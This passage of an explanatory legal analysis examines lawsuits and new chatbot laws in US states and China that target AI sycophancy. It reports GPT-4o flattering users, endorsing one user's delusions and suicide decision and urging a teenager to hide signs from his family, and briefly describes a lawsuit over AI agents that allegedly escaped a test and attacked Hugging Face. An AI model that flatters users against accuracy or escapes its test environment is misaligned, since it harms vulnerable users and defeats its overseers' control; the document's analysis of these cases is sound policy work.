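Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses the company of breaking consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

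OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. These measures may address some of the claims about children, but they do little for an adult like Brooks. OpenAI's statement also doesn't address the allegation that ChatGPT was designed to be agreeable.

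A court may never rule on that allegation, because the suits could settle. They follow an approach that the states used to win $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the case against Meta over teenagers ended in a settlement in August 2026. A settlement with OpenAI could still require the company to test for sycophancy or publish its results, but it would not decide whether flattery is deceptive or unfair.

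### California's case about runaway agents

California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 over computer attacks rather than sycophancy (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law.

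The case shows how California treats behaviour that nobody ordered. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state focuses on what people at the company knew, what they decided and what they had told the public about their safeguards, and doesn't try to prove that the agents intended anything.

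A state could argue the same way about sycophancy. It would have to show that OpenAI knew its models tended to flatter, released them without testing for it and assured people that they were safe, rather than that OpenAI deliberately planned the flattery. The facts of April 2025 fit this argument much better than Florida's claim that the flattery was a deliberate feature. However, the harm is harder to prove than harm from a cyberattack, because people usually don't know that they have been flattered, whereas Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked.

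### Sycophancy as a design defect

Private claimants go further than the states and plead that sycophancy made the product defective. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group for people harmed by technology, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other law firms before October 2026. California courts are handling many of them together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, so that one judge can decide the questions they share. The group filed four more on the day the eight states sued, and Bernard and Hendrix report that it expects them to be added to that proceeding.

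Adam Raine's parents say that heightened sycophancy was one of the design features that made GPT-4o unsafe. California law gives claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The second way fits sycophancy well because a judge would compare the flattering design with a feasible alternative, and OpenAI has the data on both. GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it came out four months after Raine died, and OpenAI could argue that it did not yet have a better model to offer. OpenAI could have used a different system prompt at the time, since it did so as an emergency measure later in the month Raine died.

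Florida makes a similar claim in its design defect count. It argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without "the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", which presumably include sycophancy. This is the closest the complaint comes to treating sycophancy as the legal wrong.

A design claim requires an injury and proof that the defect caused it, but not a false statement or bad intent. That proof is at least possible for Lines, whose doubts GPT-4o allegedly dismissed. Product liability doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so an American café owner who lost her savings would have no design claim. The court in the coordinated proceeding does not appear to have ruled yet on whether sycophancy is a defect.

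| Suit | Main legal basis | Part played by sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Consumer protection, product liability, negligence, fraud, nuisance | Evidence of danger and manipulation, and implicitly a design defect |
| Eight states | Mainly consumer protection, with privacy law in some | Evidence of manipulation and of false promises of safety |
| California | Unfair competition, nuisance | None, since the case is about cyberattacks |
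| Private suits in California | Mainly product liability and negligence | A design defect |

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, including court judgments that punish it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech, and that neither a state nor a jury may penalise the company for an encouraging opinion.

The best-known ruling on this defence is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as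 expression.

The ruling is provisional because the court made it before hearing any evidence. It doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Another judge could easily disagree, since people plainly read chatbots' answers as language and learn from them.

Another part of the ruling may matter more for sycophancy. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. It isn't obvious which side of that line flattery falls on. "Your plan is investor-ready" is an opinion, and a judgment against it would look like punishment for an idea. But the tendency to review a plan more favorably because the user wrote it is a fault in how the app selects its answers, regardless of what the plan is for or which opinion the app gives.

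The distinction will not satisfy everyone, because correcting the fault requires changing what the assistant says. A court order to make the assistant disagree with users more often would raise a serious First Amendment problem. An order to test for sycophancy before release, or to warn people about it, would interfere with speech much less, though companies sometimes challenge compulsory warnings too.

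Free speech is a poor defence to the claims about advertising. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and a statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is OpenAI's own speech, written to win customers. This is probably another reason the states put false promises first.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore usually sue only whoever wrote it. Social media companies have relied on this protection for decades.

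Section 230's immunity is a poor fit for ChatGPT, which writes its own answers. A company loses the immunity for any information it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. OpenAI trained the model, and no third party wrote the sentence telling Lines that he might have a spiritual calling.

Because a sycophantic assistant often repeats what the user has just written, OpenAI could argue that the delusion was information provided by the user. It would lack this argument if the model had invented a fact. Lines did first raise the idea that he was the son of man. But he claims that the model harmed him by endorsing the idea, not by repeating it, and the endorsement came only from the model.

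No court seems to have settled whether Section 230 protects a chat assistant's own answers. The Garcia ruling doesn't decide the question, because Character Technologies did not rely on the section when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. The section gives OpenAI even less protection against claims over its advertisements, which are clearly the company's own words.

### User choice

People choose to use ChatGPT, and some paying customers protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The company can argue that consumers could reasonably have avoided any injury by closing the app, choosing a different personality or asking a friend.

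The argument from choice depends on what the user knew. People can avoid a danger only if they recognise it, and Rathje and colleagues found that participants regarded a validating chatbot as unbiased. Florida argues that the public could not avoid the harms because OpenAI made no effort to tell people about them. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 failure, though few customers read a company's technical posts. The argument from choice is weakest for a child or a person in a manic episode and strongest for an adult who kept using GPT-4o after reading about its flattery.

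User choice also affects how a court weighs benefits. Florida compares the dangers of ChatGPT with the benefits of using it at all, so OpenAI can point to the hundreds of millions of people who get useful help from it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would support the company, because an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot made people's answers more accurate. A state would do better to attack only the flattery. The court would then have to weigh the benefits of the flattery itself, and in the same experiment the chatbot lost most of its advantage when the researchers made it more sycophantic.

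### Disclosed limitations

ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and such warnings have already helped OpenAI in a defamation case. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court reasoned in part that a reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it and soon found that it was untrue.

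That ruling is of limited use against the states because Walters had to show how one reader understood one statement, whereas a consumer court considers the overall impression that the company's marketing and product give reasonable customers. Small print doesn't usually correct the impression left by a misleading headline, and Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT managing farms, finances and healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong.

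The notice also gives customers little reason to doubt a compliment. A state could therefore plead that OpenAI's failure to disclose sycophancy is a deceptive omission. This is probably the most direct way to treat flattery itself as unlawful under existing law, because the state would not have to prove that any particular compliment was false. It would have to show that OpenAI knew about the tendency, which the company's own publications establish for GPT-4o, and that customers would have cared. Florida's failure-to-warn count is broad enough to cover this omission, but the dangers it lists are self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline.

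OpenAI could easily defeat future claims of this kind by telling users, where they type, that ChatGPT tends to agree with them. The attorneys general asked for a more general warning in the same place. A warning about agreement might help the retired teacher decide whether to subscribe. It would be a much weaker defense against a design defect claim by someone like Lines, who already suspected manipulation but kept talking to ChatGPT.

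## Statutes written for chatbots

Under older consumer law, a court has to decide whether flattery is deceptive or unfair. Legislatures have since passed laws specifically about AI, and a few mention praise or flattery. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, more than 30 US states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. China has adopted national rules.

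Whether these laws cover sycophancy depends largely on whether a company's liability is based on its intention, the purpose of a feature or just what the chatbot writes. Suppose a 15-year-old shows an assistant a short story with a muddled ending, and the assistant tells her it is ready for a publisher. New York's 2026 act is the only law in the table that seems to forbid that reply outright.

| Law | General assistants covered | What makes a company liable | Who enforces it | In force |
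|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Yes | Intending to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | Attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Probably | Missing disclosures or safeguards | Injured users | Since January 2026 |
| New York companion law of 2025 | Unclear | Missing disclosures or crisis protocol | Attorney general | Since November 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Probably, if they remember users | Missing disclosures or crisis protocol, or too little done to stop manipulating minors | Attorney general and injured users | From January 2027 |
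| New York act of 2026 | Yes, it seems | Offering banned features to minors or users of unknown age | Attorney general | From January 2027 |
| China's measures | Only for ongoing emotional interaction | Mostly the effect on users | Internet regulator and other agencies | Since July 2026 |

### Texas and the requirement of intention

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*) covers all kinds of AI systems. It prohibits developing or deploying one "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to physically harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

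Most sycophancy causes none of these harms. The café owner lost her savings, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had broken modern cryptography, but neither was physically hurt or broke the law. Michael Lines attempted suicide, and he alleges that GPT-4o endorsed his decision that day. Texas would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, and someone who thinks the company was reckless could doubt that it had this aim.

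The Texas act defines an AI system much as the EU's does, including that a system may have an "implicit objective". The state could therefore borrow the European Commission's argument that the objective can belong to the system itself. That argument would probably fail, because the ban concerns how a person develops or deploys the system, and an effect on users isn't enough to breach it. The ban applies much more clearly to someone who sets up a bot to talk members of an online forum into hurting themselves.

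An earlier draft of the Texas act came closer to covering the café case. It separately banned systems that "intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", under a heading about circumventing informed decision-making. This ban would still have required intent, and the final act dropped it.

The act is also lenient with companies that break it. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company fixes it and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the state can't sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

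Under the Texas law, a company also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing, and the text doesn't expressly require it to fix the problem. EU law is nearly the opposite, since a provider that discovers harmful flattery and doesn't fix it is in a worse position than before the discovery. The Texas rule does at least encourage companies to test. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand that a company explain how it measures its system's performance and what limitations it knows about, which might reveal whether it has ever measured sycophancy.

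### California's veto and the disclosure laws

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide on two bills about companion chatbots. One of them, AB 1064, came very close to defining sycophancy. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating the child above accuracy or the child's safety. Under that test, a company could not have defended itself by showing that nobody designed the behaviour.

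Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that its broad restrictions might end up banning children from using chatbots altogether. His concern was reasonable, because every assistant in the recent benchmarks is sycophantic toward some users, so few companies could have promised that theirs was not foreseeably capable of sycophancy.

He signed the other bill, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for damages.

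An earlier version of the California bill included a duty to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally" and required regular outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Neither requirement became law. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's law won't be enough in Washington and Oregon, which restrict manipulative engagement.

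New York's first companion law is similar to SB 243. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

These duties may save lives, but they do little about flattery. Cheng's team found that flattery influenced people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. Suicide protocols also start too late for someone like Lines, whose first messages about being the "son of man" were alarming but didn't mention suicide. OpenAI says ChatGPT frequently referred Adam Raine to help, but even frequent referrals don't stop the rest of a conversation from doing harm.

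Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, deals with part of this problem. If someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the law requires a further intervention based on clinical best practice (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

AB 1064 has a partial successor in California. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. As described, the law does not ban validating children at the expense of accuracy. But any serious risk assessment should cover sycophancy, which JCOTS includes among the design features associated with emotional harm.

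Connecticut has adopted a test similar to AB 1064's. From 2027, companies may not offer minors a companion bot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues add that the law covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which would include ChatGPT.

### Washington's rule on excessive praise

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a company to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if it knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot to minors. These are techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. One of the eight examples is "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

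The act is about companion chatbots, but its definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". An assistant that remembers its users probably qualifies. Productivity tools are exempt only if companies use them solely for productivity, and a tool that builds a relationship and provokes emotional responses is not exempt.

The word "designed" makes it harder to apply the statute to sycophancy. A company could argue that its assistant's praise emerged from training and wasn't designed to do anything. This argument has some force because only three of the eight examples contain the word, which suggests that the legislature included it for a reason. But a company also makes a design choice when it picks one version of a model over another, as OpenAI did in April 2025. If a company chose a version knowing that its flattery was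 bringing teenagers back, it would be hard to deny that the praise was designed to prolong use.

Washington may not need to establish who designed a chatbot's behavior. The law's list of examples is not exhaustive, so unplanned praise could still be a manipulative technique if it prolongs an emotional relationship. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures, so the state can ask what a company did to prevent the problem. A company that has never checked how its assistant praises teenagers would struggle to show that it met this requirement.

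The 15-year-old writer would still have a weak case. Overpraising one short story doesn't create an emotional relationship, although months of such praise might help create one.

The act fits Raine's case better, but mainly because of other examples in its list. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave a sign that his family might find, which resembles "encouraging minors to withhold information from parents". That is one of the examples that don't include the word "designed".

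Breaking the act counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general can sue. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* points out that individuals can sue too. However, private claims under that law require an injury to business or property, which is easier to show for a parent who paid for a subscription than for a child who became depressed.

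The act gives adults disclosures and a crisis protocol, but no protection from manipulative engagement. Pincus's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony* had cited GPT-4o's sycophancy to Washington's legislators as a reason to regulate. A follow-up in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked them to extend the rules on manipulation to all users, since many adults are vulnerable too.

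A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of it.

### New York's ban on flattery

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* prohibits AI companions from using features the state considers unsafe for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include features whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user."

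That description doesn't mention what the company intended, whether the child became attached or whether anyone came to harm. If the attorney general can enforce it as written, sycophancy is unlawful whether it emerged from training or someone planned it. The reply about the short story would count, because it puts flattering the girl ahead of accuracy.

The law also seems to cover general assistants. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law exempts internal business tools, customer service bots and tools that help with efficiency, research or technical problems. But a tool open to the public loses its exemption if it can talk about anything else, as ChatGPT can. Brinsa also concludes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026)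 that general assistants can fall under the law.

Companies must withhold the banned features from anyone whose age they have not checked. If the retired novelist lived in Albany and had not proved that he was an adult, his assistant would have to be as honest about his chapters as it would with a child.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Levy adds that a court could order the company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

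A strict reading of the ban could put every major assistant in breach the day it takes effect, since even the best model in the FIGS tests sometimes gave in to users or flattered them. The attorney general will have to decide how much flattery justifies a lawsuit. A company might also raise a free speech defence, which would be stronger here than against a false advertising claim.

### China's rule on catering to users

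China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. Article 8, as translated in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), forbids providers from "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction" and damaging users' real relationships. It separately forbids emotional manipulation and similar methods that lead users into "unreasonable decisions" against their own interests.

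Neither ban mentions intent, but excessive flattery alone does not break the first. In Latham & Watkins' translation, the flattery must cause dependency or addiction and also damage the user's relationships. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa reads the same way. Just Security treats dependency and damaged relationships as alternatives, which would make the ban much broader. On the narrower reading, the ban would not cover flattery that led a user to rely on a chatbot every night if she still saw her friends.

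The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions is closer to the café case. It covers financial decisions by adults and, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not require significant harm. Under Article 13, a provider that discovers a user is facing a major financial loss must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, so a provider covered by that rule might have to alert the café owner's sister.

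However, the measures probably wouldn't cover an assistant that reviewed her plan. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, question-and-answer tools and educational services that don't involve such interaction. If she talked to the assistant every evening about her hopes and fears for the café, the exclusion would be harder to claim.

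Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company whose model became sycophantic by accident could say it had no such goal. But the article also requires providers to find and correct systematic errors promptly, and a measurable tendency to agree with users could well be one.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, enforces the measures with several other agencies. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. For a large company, an order to stop providing the service is a much greater threat. Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

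The measures have changed companion features more than ordinary assistants. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created characters, as did Tencent. All three left their general assistants alone. This is a reasonable reading of the exclusions, but general assistants are the kind of product that Lines and Raine used. JCOTS argues that the distinction between companions and general chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design.

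Dong and Wang, two Chinese legal scholars writing in 2026, also find the measures' main concepts poorly defined. They would consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. The current rules give it to children and older people, so a 34-year-old with bipolar disorder would get only the general safeguards.

### Whether "excessive praise" is too vague

Before Washington passed its act, the Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticised the phrase "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". The think tank argued that, without a definition, courts would have to judge tone, context and intent and would reach different results, and that companies would restrict harmless conversations to protect themselves. It preferred requirements that are easier to check, such as telling users the chatbot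 is not human.

The legislators kept the phrase, but the final text partly addresses the criticism. It covers only praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, which excludes ordinary compliments. The Washington State Legislature's first version required companies to prohibit manipulative techniques outright, whereas the act requires only reasonable measures to prohibit them. A company that tests its assistant and fixes the problems it finds should therefore not be liable for one gushing reply.

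The word "designed" makes the rule clearer but weaker against sycophancy. Companies can be confident that a stray compliment is lawful, but they can also argue that nobody designed the flattery. New York's ban, as Fox Rothschild describes it, has no such qualification, so it covers unplanned flattery, but companies will find it harder to know when they have complied. Officials could help by using the act's rulemaking section to say how they will measure flattery.

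Some kinds of praise are quite practical to measure. A regulator could run the same comparison on school essays as on business plans and count any extra praise for the user's own work as excessive. This would not work for compliments on a teenager's character or feelings, because an honest answer depends on who is asking. The Reason Foundation's criticism is much stronger in those cases.

JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content. For example, a state could require companies to test for sycophancy before each release without defining how much praise is too much. JCOTS also admits there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population. That is a reason to begin with testing and public reporting, which would help show whether they do.

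### Whether the rules discourage warmth

Companies may also respond to these laws by making their assistants cold. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes chatbot bills as attempts to define "a healthy synthetic relationship", which is hard for a legislature to do. Just Security says of the Chinese rule that the same comfort may be harmless for one person and a dependency for another.

The worry seems realistic given what happened in China. The companies behind Doubao and Qwen gave only about ten days' notice before removing the characters, some of which people had modelled on dead relatives. Some users grieved and others were angry, though some parents were relieved. The closures are weaker evidence about praise, because the companies removed whole companions rather than adjusting how an assistant gives feedback.

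The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warns that companies may withdraw or restrict educational tools that students from poorer families use instead of private tutors. Washington exempts narrow classroom tools, but the New York exemptions that Bot Mutiny describes don't mention teaching. Fox Rothschild's list of banned features also includes outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions. A cautious company might therefore stop its assistant from writing "I liked your opening" to the young writer, even if the opening was good.

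The drafters mainly answer that the danger to children justifies the restrictions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, said that legislators must act to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Senate sponsor drew on current research on young users and worked on the bill with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young people leave, to make them feel guilty and keep them talking.

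These are good reasons to stop chatbots from pretending to be hurt, but weaker reasons to ban compliments about a short story. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) likewise describes the target as simulated companionship, through features such as personification and emotional engagement, but an assistant can overpraise a story without pretending to be a friend.

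A better answer to the objection is that an assistant can be both honest and warm, as Pulipaka and colleagues found with a prompt that asked for accuracy and warmth. It could tell the girl that finishing a story at 15 is an achievement and that the ending needs work.
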